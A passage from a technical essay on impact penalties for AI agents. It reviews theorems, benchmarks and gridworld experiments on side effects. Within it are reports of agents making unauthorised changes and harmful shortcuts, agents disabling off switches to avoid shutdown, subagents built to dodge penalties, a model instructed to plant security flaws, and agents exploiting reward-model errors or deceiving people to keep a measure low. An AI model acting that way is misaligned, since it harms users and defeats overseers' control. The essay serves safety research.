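This need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. A second theorem gives the conditions for a guaranteed loss. For every level of utility, the set of possible states at least that good must be closed and bounded, which means roughly that no attribute can go to an extreme without pulling utility below that level. If so, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually brings utility down to any level, however low, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is also necessary, because without it there is some incomplete proxy that the agent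 can maximise while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. For example, suppose there are two attributes, people value a unit of each equally, and the resources allow one unit of the first to be swapped for one unit of the second. The agent could then go on swapping forever without making anyone worse off.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the loss with a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. If the proxy contains only revenue and engagement, maximizing it raises those two to about 7.1 each and lowers the others to 0, for a total of about 14.1. In their simulation, which began with high diversity and well-being, utility rose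 at first, levelled off and then fell below its starting point. Utility also eventually fell below its starting point when the proxy contained any other pair of attributes.

The theorems do not apply directly to an agent with an impact penalty. They assume that the proxy keeps rising with each attribute in it, but a capped task reward stops rising, and a penalty on deviation pulls its variables back toward the baseline. The reservoir agent stops after taking 4 cm from the valley because it has nothing more to gain. However, the swap in the proof still works while an agent has something to gain, and an agent may always have a little left to gain, as the broom did when it was 99.9% sure its cauldron was full.

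Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell see their results as support for impact penalties. They show that people can do better by using a reward function that refers to the full state of the world, or by updating the proxy as the agent works. To refer to the full state, an impact penalty has to cover the attributes that the task reward leaves out, which are the ones the designers had trouble listing.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends this model to an agent that cares about all the same attributes as people do, and gives conditions under which maximising its version of value can still be catastrophic. So tracking every variable may not be enough, and designers would also need to weigh the variables well enough against one another.

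How bad such a loss is depends on the comparison. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object that theory in this area usually compares an agent with the best possible one, a comparison that doesn't distinguish a disappointing result from a disaster. They propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The orthogonal value is what they would get if the world followed a course unrelated to their preferences, without the benefits that people have built up. The degree of catastrophe is how far the agent's performance falls from the first toward the second. In their small gridworld the baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves 3.9 has fallen halfway from the first to the second.

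The baseline value and the inaction baseline of an impact penalty describe much the same world, one without the agent. But the penalty measures how far the tracked variables are from their values in that world, while Marklund and colleagues measure how much of that world's value people have lost, so an agent with a penalty of 0 can be anywhere on their scale.

### Finished tasks with damage outside the check

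Tests of current AI agents show how much a fixed check can leave out. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving emails, calendars and support tickets. Each task has two checks. One tests whether the agent achieved the goal, and the other compares every change the agent made with a list of changes the user authorised. For example, an agent might reply to a customer as requested but also comment on an internal ticket that nobody mentioned.

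Across 11 models, the agents achieved the goal in 89.2% of runs. In 12.8% of those successful runs, they also made at least one unauthorised change. The 12.8% includes runs on 45 tasks where the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask a question before changing anything. These tasks have no goal conditions, so every run on them counts as achieving the goal. On the other 156 tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

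Success rates were a poor guide to how often models made unauthorised changes. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 achieved the goal about equally often, in 88.1% and 87.6% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of all runs and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. Such changes were also about twice as common when the item was linked to others, as with a recurring meeting or a customer email with a related ticket. These models are no longer the newest, and the benchmark measures whether a change was authorised, not whether it hurt anyone.

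SABench can check for unauthorised changes because every change in its small world goes through one of three tools. The researchers can therefore compare a complete record of changes with a list of permissions, much as in whitelisting. Designers of a robot or a power plant have no such record. A list of permitted changes also doesn't solve the problem of getting agents to follow it. When the researchers told three of the models to follow a confirmation policy, unauthorised changes fell by 52–71%, but the share of goals achieved also fell, by 13–17 percentage points.

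Coding agents can do more damage because they can run commands on a whole computer. *VERIHARM-BENCH* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) contains 150 coding tasks in which a careless solution passes the original test but does a specific harm, which a second, hidden test detects. In one task, the user wants a script that appends one file to another without duplicating the content if it runs twice. The agent's script avoided duplicates by emptying the source file after copying it. The merged file was correct, so the agent passed the original test, but the user had lost the source file.

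Four agents, based on Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, completed 95.1% of the tasks on average. They completed the task but caused the harm in 58.2% of all runs, and completed it without the harm in only 37.0%. GPT-5.6 Sol did best, at 44.7%.

These percentages don't measure how often coding agents cause harm in everyday work. Chen and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 to reword ordinary tasks until a weaker agent caused harm, then kept the 150 examples that the same two models rated highest. Still, harms found with weaker agents often recurred with stronger ones. Some of the tests may also be unfair to the agents, since human reviewers accepted only 84% of a sample of 25 tasks as valid.

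The hidden tests also miss some harms, because each one checks for a single harm and only in the final state of the computer. An agent that gave everyone access to a private file and later restored the restriction would pass, even if someone had read the file in between. An impact penalty that the designers calculate once at the end would miss this harm too.

Neither study gave its agents an impact penalty or trained them against one. The damage seems to come from guessing what the user wanted or taking a convenient shortcut, not from trying to keep a measure low, so the studies can't show whether an agent with a penalty would move its damage to wherever the penalty doesn't apply, as the reservoir agent does. A penalty might have helped in some of these tasks. If it tracked every file on the computer, it would have counted the emptied source file as a large change. If it tracked only the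 merged file, the agent would have had no reason to leave the source file alone.

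## Penalising lost options instead of changed variables

When a coding agent empties a source file, the owner's main loss is that they can no longer use what was in it. Some impact penalties are meant to measure this kind of loss directly. They compare what the agent could still achieve after an action with what it could have achieved from the baseline, regardless of which variables changed. Designers then don't have to list everything that matters, because destroying something useful usually makes many possible goals impossible to achieve.

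### Impact as a change in what people can achieve

TurnTrout (2019), in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact*, argues that people judge an event's impact by how much it changes their ability to get what they want, which he calls their attainable utility, rather than by how much it changes the world. Kaj Sotala, commenting on the post, gave the example of a large stack of money. Its owner hardly cares whether it lies fifty steps to the left or to the right. Moving it to the moon would be a disaster for the owner, but moving it from there to another star system would make no further difference, even though the second move is much farther.

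Another commenter, riceissa, replied that changes to the world are at least easy to calculate, whereas an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to work out what people can achieve. If researchers could give it that understanding, they might not need an impact penalty. Matthew Barnett answered that a rough idea of people's goals may be enough for a penalty, even if maximizing it would be disastrous. TurnTrout answered that the theory describes why people find things impactful and isn't a design for an AI.

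The commenter johnswentworth raised the most damaging objection, that people's goals refer to their own picture of the world, which may be wrong. Someone who believes in ghosts may want the ghosts to be happy, and an AI that preserves what this person expects to achieve can do so by deceiving them. TurnTrout agreed and added a worse case, in which a person is about to drive off a cliff. What they expect to achieve will drop sharply when they notice, so the AI has a reason to distract them. He accepted that the formal definitions "aren't quite right enough to use as an explicit objective".

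Implemented penalties avoid this problem by measuring what the agent itself can achieve, as a proxy for what people can achieve. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, explain why the proxy might work. Spilling paint in a factory interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor, and breaking a machine interferes with the goal of making any product that machine could make. The correct goal, which the designers failed to write down, is probably among the goals affected.

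### Three measures

Relative reachability, from Krakovna and colleagues, is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each possible state:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the actual state, s′ is the baseline state, and x runs through all |S| states. R(s; x) is γᵣ to the power of the number of steps on the quickest route from s to x, or 0 if there is no route. The discount factor γᵣ is 1 in the undiscounted version. Taking the maximum with 0 separately for each state removes gains from the sum, so an agent can't make up for losing one option by gaining another. A measure that only counted options would not penalise an agent for replacing the sushi on the conveyor belt with a vase.

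Attainable utility preservation, from Turner and colleagues, uses a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are other goals that the agent might have had. The agent receives

R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the task reward, a is the action and ∅ is the null action. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and pursued only that goal afterward. The denominator makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards, and λ has the same role as μ. Because of the absolute value, gains in ability add to the penalty as much as losses do.

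The future-task method, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds a bonus instead of subtracting a penalty:

bonus = β · D · Σᵢ F(i) · γ^max(Nᵢ, N′ᵢ)

F(i) is the probability that the agent's next task will be to reach state i. Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach i from the actual state, and N′ᵢ is the number from the baseline state. D is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ at each step before that. The bonus depends on the larger of Nᵢ and N′ᵢ, so the agent gains nothing by making a future task easier than it would have been from the baseline state. If nothing happens by chance, this method creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

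### Pushing a box aside or into a corner

In the box experiment, the unreachability penalty could not distinguish a careful push from one that left the box stuck. A simplified version of that room shows why the newer measures can. It has four possible arrangements:

- Start: the box is in the way and the agent is on the near side.
- Aside: the agent has pushed the box to the right.
- Back: the box is in the way again, but the agent is on the far side.
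- Corner: the box is stuck for good.

The agent can reach all four arrangements from the start. After the careful push it can reach every arrangement except the starting one, and after the careless push it can reach only the corner. With no discounting, relative reachability is 1/4 for the careful push and 3/4 for the careless one. If all four arrangements are equally likely future tasks, the sum in the future-task bonus is 3/4 for the careful push and 1/4 for the careless one.

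For attainable utility preservation, take two auxiliary reward functions with arbitrary values:

| Auxiliary goal | Start | Aside | Back | Corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

For simplicity, this example treats the agent's attainable reward as the highest value it can still reach. If the agent leaves the box alone, it can get 0.9 on A and 0.7 on B, a total of 1.6. The careful push lowers A to 0.6 and leaves B at 0.7, a change of 0.3. The careless push lowers them to 0.4 and 0.3, a change of 0.9. Dividing by 1.6 and multiplying by 0.67, the default λ used by Turner and colleagues, gives penalties of about 0.13 and 0.38. If the goal is worth 1 point and the careful route loses 0.1 for extra moves, the agent scores 0.77 with the careful push and 0.62 with the careless one.

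Neither goal discourages pushing the box into the corner, and goal A even rewards it twice as much as pushing the box aside. The corner is worse only because the agent has no choice left once the box is there.

### Interference, offsetting and the weather

Changing the deviation measure does not remove the problems that come from the baseline, as the sushi and vase experiments showed. Krakovna and colleagues show how easily interference arises when the future-task bonus has no baseline. Suppose the world will move irreversibly from state 0 to state 1 unless the agent stops it. An agent with no other reward gains by stopping the change whenever F(0) is greater than (1 − γ) · F(1). With γ at 0.99, this holds when reaching state 0 is more than 1% as likely to be the future task as reaching state 1. In the sushi world, the agent without a baseline interfered in every episode, while the agent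 with an inaction baseline never did. They also proved that in deterministic worlds, an agent with the baseline can't increase its bonus by departing from the default actions.

Weather control is a harder test, because the agent would build it in order to stay near the baseline. Suppose that the weather at the end of the month will follow one of ten patterns. It will follow pattern 1 if the agent does nothing and pattern 2 if the agent does its task. With a control system, the agent could choose any of the ten. Counting each pattern that the agent can bring about as one option gives these penalties:

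| Plan | Patterns within reach | Penalty on losses only | Penalty on losses and gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Do the task | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Do the task and control the weather | All ten | 0 | 9 |

If only losses count, the control system removes the penalty by putting pattern 1 back within reach, which recreates the stasis incentive. If gains count too, the control system has the largest penalty in the table. This protects against the stasis incentive only if the system makes enough patterns possible. With only two possible patterns, controlling the weather would incur a penalty of 1, and doing the task without controlling it would incur a penalty of 2.

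Usually the agent could not predict which pattern its task would lead to. Suppose all ten are equally likely whether or not it does the task, and an auxiliary goal gives 1 point for pattern 1. The agent can expect 0.1 points on that goal if it does nothing, 0.1 if it does the task, and 1 if it controls the weather. A penalty on losses is then 0 for every plan, so it gives the agent no reason to build the control system or to avoid building it. A penalty that also counts gains is still 0 for the task but 0.9 for the control system. The agent can't avoid this penalty by tossing a coin to decide the weather, as it could when the penalty compared probabilities, because the measure counts what the agent could bring about, whatever it then does. With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent receives this penalty only once, so it might still build the system if it expected enough later tasks.

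The penalty can also miss changes to anything the state description leaves out. If the description omits groundwater, the agent can drain it and still reach every state in the description. Designers may also need to weight the states by how much people care about them, and Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback.

### The off switch

The choice between penalizing losses and penalizing all changes also determines whether an agent resists shutdown. Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld where the episode ends after two steps unless the agent disables an off switch. The agent must disable the switch to reach its goal, but the designers want it to accept shutdown and leave the task unfinished.

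Krakovna and colleagues tested their penalties in the same world with the inaction baseline. Under relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch only when the penalty ignored gains. In the baseline the agent is off and can achieve nothing, so staying on counts entirely as a gain. A penalty on losses alone ignores that gain, so the agent disables the switch and collects its reward.

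With the starting-state baseline, every agent left the switch alone, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Krakovna and colleagues had no results for the stepwise inaction baseline, because their way of computing it did not work in this world. They note that the difference between the two kinds of penalty disappears in an older test world, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

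A penalty that counts gained options as well as lost ones would take points from an agent that made many useful things possible, for itself and for everyone else.

Comparing only one step ahead can also hide the gain. Suppose the single auxiliary goal gives 1 point for each step the agent is still running, and γ is 0.996. Disabling the switch now gives the agent an expected 250 points. Waiting one step and then disabling it gives 249, so the penalty is only 1. If the agent instead simulates continuing to do nothing, it compares 250 with 0. Turner and colleagues' simplest agent, which learned from experience and compared one step at a time, failed this test.

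### Random goals in small worlds

Turner and colleagues used four other gridworlds, where the agent could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person pacing back and forth, put a rescued vase back on a belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. The agent earned 1 point for completing its task and lost 2 points from its performance score if it caused the side effect, but it never observed that deduction. By default, it had 30 auxiliary reward functions with random values, so none of them related to crates, people or vases.

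In the crate world, as few as five random functions were enough to prevent the side effect. If different goals had little in common, the researchers would have needed an enormous number of functions before one resembled "don't have side effects". They take the result as evidence that an agent's ability to achieve one goal rises and falls with its ability to achieve others. That is plausible in a tiny world, where most goals depend on the same few objects. They also compared versions of their planning agent with one that used relative reachability, and the results favoured attainable utility preservation.

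The formula also limits how large λ can be. Reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent can get no reward for any auxiliary goal, so the penalty for finishing is exactly λ. The net reward for finishing is 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes if λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues think that lowering λ until the agent becomes useful reduces the risk of deploying one that isn't cautious enough, though Armstrong and Levinstein doubted that this procedure was safe. In the crate world, side effects began to appear when λ was small.

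### Larger worlds

Relative reachability requires the agent to estimate a route between every pair of states, which is impossible in a large world. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test and said that relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments.

Krakovna and colleagues tried to solve this for the future-task method with a neural network that estimates how hard it is to get from one state to another. They tested it in puzzles where an agent collects coins and can take shortcuts by pushing boxes where it can't retrieve them. In a puzzle with two boxes, the agent got both stuck without the bonus, none with the exact bonus, and 0.53 on average with the network's estimate. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and the agent using the estimate got 1.04 stuck on average.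 The estimated version also interfered with the sushi in about 5% of episodes.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game on a large grid where cells live or die according to their neighbours, as in Conway's Game of Life. An agent can disturb a pattern just by walking up to it, and the disturbance can spread. The agent earns reward by creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The side-effect score measures how much the final arrangement of green cells differs from what it would have been without the agent. The score is 0 if the agent disturbs no green cells, and each disturbed pattern adds about 4.

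Random reward functions would have been too hard to learn in a world with billions of states, so the researchers let the agent explore at random for 100,000 steps and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning how much of that reward it could obtain, then 3.9 million steps on the task with the penalty. For comparison, the researchers trained an agent without a penalty using the same learning algorithm, PPO.

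| Task | Reward compared with the agent without a penalty | Side effects compared with that agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells (easy) | Higher | 27.8% |
| Remove red cells (easy) | About the same | About 75% |
| Create grey cells, with more green cells nearby | Lower | 63% |
| Create grey cells while new cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

The penalty cut side effects in every task and lowered the reward in only one. The first figure may overstate the benefit, because in a separate set of runs on the same easy task, the default settings left just over half the side effects and 98% of the reward. Adding auxiliary goals had made the agent safer in the small gridworlds but did not do so here, and the researchers could not explain why. When they raised the penalty's scale far enough, the agent stopped moving.

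They also tested a penalty on the number of cells that differed from the starting state. In the two tasks where the agent with attainable utility preservation did worst on side effects, the agent with this simpler penalty caused fewer of them but earned less reward. In the task where new cells appear at random, it wandered erratically and usually earned nothing.

These tests measure only damage to green cells. They contain no off switch and no way to take control of the surroundings, so they don't show whether the penalty on gains works outside tiny worlds. The four main comparisons also tested agents in the environments they had trained in. In the separate set of runs, some versions still caused fewer side effects without losing reward when every episode took place in a new environment.

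### Acting through a subagent

Armstrong's objection about subagents is especially serious for these measures, because they refer to the agent's own abilities. If the agent builds a second agent, anything the second agent can do counts only if it changes what the first agent can achieve. Suppose the first agent could earn 10 points on an auxiliary goal by itself, and that it can build a subagent capable of earning 100:

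| Subagent | Points the first agent could earn | Penalty on losses only | Penalty on losses and gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Obeys every order | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Takes over everything and obeys no orders | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Obeys orders until the first agent has earned 10 points | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the penalty counts only losses, an obedient subagent is enough to avoid it. If the penalty also counts gains, the subagent has to help the first agent just enough to keep the first agent's abilities unchanged. The subagent can use the rest of its power for the first agent's task.

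Looking further ahead doesn't solve this. If the subagent keeps the first agent's abilities constant, every simulation of the future gives the same 10 points. The inaction baseline doesn't help either, because the points would be the same if the subagent had never existed.

One reply is that such a subagent would be difficult to build. Its help would have to match what the first agent could have done alone on every auxiliary goal, even while the subagent was being built. With many random goals, any mistake would add to the penalty. This makes the plan less attractive to a weak agent, but a very capable one might succeed.

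Designers could also include the agent's own task among the auxiliary goals. The subagent is useful only because it gets more of the task done, so building it should raise the reward the first agent can expect from the task. This works well if the task reward has no limit. If the reward is capped at 10 points and the agent could already get 9.9, even an extremely powerful subagent adds at most 0.1.

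A third possibility is to measure what someone other than the agent can achieve, such as the people nearby. A subagent that took over those people's resources would then add to the penalty, however it treated the agent that built it. But the designers would have to model what those people want and believe, which carries the risk of deception that TurnTrout conceded. The agent cannot build a subagent in the gridworlds, so the experiments provide no evidence about any of these replies.

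### Adjusting the penalty while the agent works

An agent that edits software has no practical way to compute value functions for dozens of other goals. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the form of attainable utility preservation but replaces the value functions with scores from "overseers". An overseer can be a smaller language model or anything else that assigns a number to an action. The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each one is. One of them must be a cautious baseline action, such as leaving the decision to someone else. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

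U(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

U is the agent's own rating, qᵢ the score from overseer i, and a₀ the baseline action. The penalty now measures options only if an overseer's score does. When the overseers are code reviewers, it measures how differently they rate a proposed change and the cautious alternative. Because of the absolute value, a change they rate well above the cautious one incurs the same penalty as a change they rate equally far below it.

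The system adjusts λ after every action:

new λ = λ + η · (ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the loss, which in the simplest case is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if it wasn't. The user chooses α, the acceptable rate of harm, and η sets the size of the adjustments. With η at 0.3 and α at 0.05, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 harmless actions to offset the increase from one harmful action.

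This rule guarantees that the average loss over the first n actions is at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1)/n

where λ₀ is the initial scale and λ̄ is a scale so high that the agent always chooses the baseline action. When λ reaches λ̄, the agent does nothing harmful and λ starts to fall, so it can never rise much above λ̄. Since λ rises whenever harm exceeds the target, a limit on λ is also a limit on the total excess harm. If (λ̄ − λ₀)/η is 10, the guarantee for a 5% target is about 8.7% after 300 actions and 5.1% after 10,000. It applies whatever situations the agent encounters, even if an adversary chooses them. But it assumes that the baseline action is always harmless, that every other action gets a different score from at least one overseer, and that the system observes the losses.

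The researchers tested the method on 300 real software problems from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each problem, with small, medium and large budgets of steps. The small-budget solution was the baseline. In about half the problems, the large-budget solution contained a security flaw that the researchers had secretly told the model to insert. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each solution, and each copy saw the change and four random files from the project.

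| Rule for choosing a solution | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the small budget | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rate of planted flaws stayed close to the target, but under stricter targets the system failed to solve most of the extra problems that the unrestricted agent solved. The medium solutions never contained a planted flaw, so always choosing them would have avoided sabotage altogether. The experiment therefore tests whether the system can hold a target rate, not whether it is the best defence.

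In a text adventure from the MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which labels unethical choices, the unrestricted agent had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0. With a 10% target, the violation rate was 10.9% and the average reward was 49.0. In a second game, violations fell from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of the reward.

The researchers also compared the method with ordinary attainable utility preservation at a fixed λ. They used a gridworld where an agent crosses cells that are full of animals in summer and nearly empty in winter. Both methods caused harm on about 22.5–23% of steps, but the adjustable version earned a total reward of 70, compared with 62 for the fixed one. In winter the agent with the fixed penalty once waited 33 steps in the same cell, while the agent with the adjustable penalty explored almost twice as many cells. The adjustable agent also harmed more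 animals that season, 55 compared with 19, because a target for how often harm occurs allows the agent to take risks whenever it has been safe for a while.

The paper warns that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. One disaster in 10,000 actions would satisfy a 5% target. Unobserved harm is also a problem, because λ falls as though the action had been safe. With the settings above, 100 unnoticed harmful actions would lower λ by 1.5, and the agent would become less cautious while doing damage.

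## What the failure shows about optimising against a fixed measure

An overseer that misses a harmful edit and a list of variables that leaves out groundwater have the same effect: the agent does damage while its penalty stays low. Designers can close either gap once they know about it. The general argument against a fixed measure is that other gaps will remain, and that a more capable agent is more likely to use them:

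1. Among ordinary plans, measured impact rises and falls with real impact.
2. The agent looks for a plan with a high task reward and a low measured impact.
3. A more capable agent considers more plans.
4. A few plans have a low measured impact and a large real one.
5. Some of those few score higher than any ordinary plan, so an agent that comes across one will choose it.

The agent doesn't have to be hostile to people or know that the measure has a flaw. It only has to compare scores.

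Yudkowsky has named several problems that make these steps more plausible. Edge instantiation supports step 5, because the best-scoring solution tends to lie at an extreme the designers never considered. A naive impact measure, for example, might be lowest when an AI freezes all the matter it can reach. The "nearest unblocked neighbour" problem supports step 4. After designers penalise the agent's best plan, the next best is often a close variant that their definition misses, so tracking the valley's water leads the reservoir agent to the groundwater. Context change supports step 3, because a smarter AI has options it lacked during testing, such as editing people's brains so they don't notice what it has done.

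Step 1 may be true of every plan a weak agent can think of, which is why the measure looks good in tests on weak agents. Step 5 is the easiest to dispute. An agent gains nothing from a gap if it can already do its whole task by ordinary means with a penalty of 0, and using the gap may lose the agent more points than the penalty would.

### Goodhart's law

The argument is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually quoted in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". In a well-known example from 2016, an agent learned to get a high score in a racing game without completing the course.

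David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which this happens. Applied to impact penalties, they are:

- Regressional: measured impact is real impact plus some error, so the plan with the lowest measured impact probably has an error in its favour.
- Extremal: the relation that designers saw among ordinary plans breaks down among extreme ones. The number of lines an agent changes may be a fair guide to the damage in everyday edits, but a single line can delete a database.
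- Causal: the agent changes the measured quantity without changing whatever made it informative. A steady death rate is normally a sign that nothing drastic has happened, but it isn't one in Yudkowsky's cancer example.
- Adversarial: someone with other goals learns how the measure works and exploits it, for example by giving the agent a job that drains a rival's untracked wells.

The regressional variant is usually mild because the agent still reduces its real impact, though by less than the designers think. The extremal and causal variants can make the real impact larger than it would have been without a penalty.

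### When a lower penalty means more damage elsewhere

Whether a lower measured impact means a lower real impact depends on how the two vary across the agent's plans. Suppose all plans earn the same task reward, and each changes the tracked variables by some amount from 0 to 10 and the untracked ones by another amount from 0 to 10. The agent picks the plan that changes the tracked variables least.

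| How the two kinds of change are related | Tracked change | Untracked change |
|---|---|---|
| They always add up to 10 | 0 | 10 |
| They are unrelated | 0 | 5 on average |
| They are always equal | 0 | 0 |

In the top row, the penalty only moves the damage to where nobody measures it. This is roughly the situation in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, where limited resources force a trade between attributes. The total damage can also grow. If half the water leaks out of the pipe, the reservoir agent has to take 8 cm from the valley to replace 4 cm. In the middle row, the penalty does some good and no harm. In the bottom row, it works as designers hope. A robot that crosses a room more slowly, for instance, is less likely to break either the vase its designers track or the lamp they don't.

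An agent in a complicated world probably has a mixture of such plans. Suppose 999 plans in 1,000 are of the "always equal" sort, with amounts spread evenly between 0 and 10. The remaining plan is a loophole, with no tracked change and an untracked change of 10. The agent considers some number of plans at random and takes the one with the least tracked change:

| Plans considered | Chance of finding a loophole | Average untracked change |
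|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.0 |
| 30 | 3% | 0.6 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | Over 99.9% | 10.0 |

Searching more plans makes the agent safer up to about 30 plans, because it finds gentler ordinary plans. Beyond that, it increasingly finds loopholes. Designers who tested the agent only at 1, 10 and 30 plans would see the penalty work better as the search grew.

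With these invented numbers, if Armstrong and Levinstein's billions of variables made loopholes a thousand times rarer, the safest amount of search would rise from about 30 plans to about 1,000, since it grows with the square root of the rarity. An agent that considered a million plans would still probably find a loophole. Only a measure with no loopholes, or one whose loopholes all score worse than ordinary plans, would be safe at any level of search.

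### Staying close to a trusted policy

Training a language model often involves a penalty with the same form as an impact penalty. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model to people's judgements of which answers are better, then train the language model to score highly on it. Because the reward model is imperfect, they also subtract a penalty for behaving differently from the original model. The original model, called the reference policy, serves as the baseline, and the deviation measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

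D(P‖Q) = Σₓ P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here P(x) is the probability that the trained model produces output x, and Q(x) is the probability that the reference policy does. The divergence is 0 if the two behave identically and large if the trained model often does things that the reference policy almost never does.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that this penalty can fail completely. They write the reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of an output and X is the reward model's error. The result depends on how quickly the probability of a large error falls with its size under the reference policy. The error is light-tailed if that probability falls exponentially or faster, and heavy-tailed if it falls more slowly, so that enormous errors are rare but not negligible.

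For example, suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t³ in a heavy-tailed case and e⁻ᵗ in a light-tailed case. A new policy copies the reference policy except that it produces outputs with errors above t a fraction 1/t of the time. This raises its average reward by at least 1 point, whatever t is. The KL divergence comes out very differently in the two cases:

| Size of the error, t | How often the new policy exploits it | Divergence, heavy tail | Divergence, light tail |
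|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 time in 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 time in 1,000,000 | 0.00003 | 1.00 |

When the errors have a heavy tail, the agent can collect the extra reward with almost no penalty by exploiting larger errors less often. Kwa and colleagues prove that it can gain any amount of reward this way while its divergence from the reference policy shrinks toward 0 and its true value gets no better than that policy's. With a light tail, the divergence stays near 1, so the agent always incurs a penalty for the extra point of reward.

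Kwa and colleagues use "catastrophic" to mean that the optimisation achieves nothing, which is milder than a disaster. But their theorem applies to any heavy-tailed quantity, including harm. If the reference policy has a tiny chance of doing something ruinous, and the possible losses are heavy-tailed, then a policy with almost the same probabilities can have a far larger average loss. An agent that behaves like a trusted one 999,999 times in a million can still do great damage in the remaining case. Whether training would push the agent towards ruinous actions depends on whether those actions earn reward.

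If the error and the true value are independent and both light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, developers can make the trained model as good as they like by relaxing the penalty. But independence is a demanding condition, and Kwa and colleagues think reward models violate it. In one of their examples, the quality of answers follows a bell curve around 0, and the reward model makes errors only on answers whose quality is between −1 and 1. The errors average out to zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores still go to these middling answers when they have large positive errors, so selecting for higher and higher scores gives an average quality of 0. An unbiased measure is therefore not enough, and the outcome again depends on how the measured and unmeasured quantities are related.

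To find out which case real reward models resemble, the researchers scored 30,000 random sequences of tokens (the units of text that language models process) with both a small reward model and a medium-sized one. They used the medium-sized one to score 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The rewards looked light-tailed, except for one ambiguous result on random text. The researchers then searched directly for high-scoring text. A policy that used the best result 1% of the time would have had a divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03, so exploiting it was hardly worthwhile. A stronger search might have found a worse exploit, and many quantities outside reward models, such as financial returns, are known to be heavy-tailed.

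Earlier experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed that true performance falls if training continues for too long against an imperfect reward model, even a small one. Kwa and colleagues suspect this happens because error and value are dependent, as the outputs with the largest errors tend to have features that people dislike.

Their results also bear on capping the task reward, as Armstrong and Levinstein recommend. If the cap applies to each outcome, no output can earn an enormous reward, which prevents this kind of failure. If it applies only to the average reward, the agent can get close to the cap through rare, extreme outputs. It can then improve its score only by reducing the penalty, so it goes back to behaving like the reference policy and does almost no useful work. Armstrong and Levinstein cap each outcome, which is safer but can still distort a task. For example, a trading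 agent with capped rewards would have no reason to care whether a loss was large or ruinous.

### How much the designers would have to specify

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue against fixed objectives in terms of information. They call an objective consequentialist if it depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one, but they also leave the agent free to use methods that nobody has thought of, which is dangerous.

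In Marklund and colleagues' model, the designers know what they want, but it is too complex to write down in full. They give the agent a proxy, and a very capable agent finds the policy that maximises it in the real environment. The proxy can't contain more bits of information about the designers' true preferences than there are in the message they used to convey it. For a reward model, that message might be a large set of human choices between pairs of outcomes. The paper gives conditions under which a safe proxy would require an impractically large message.

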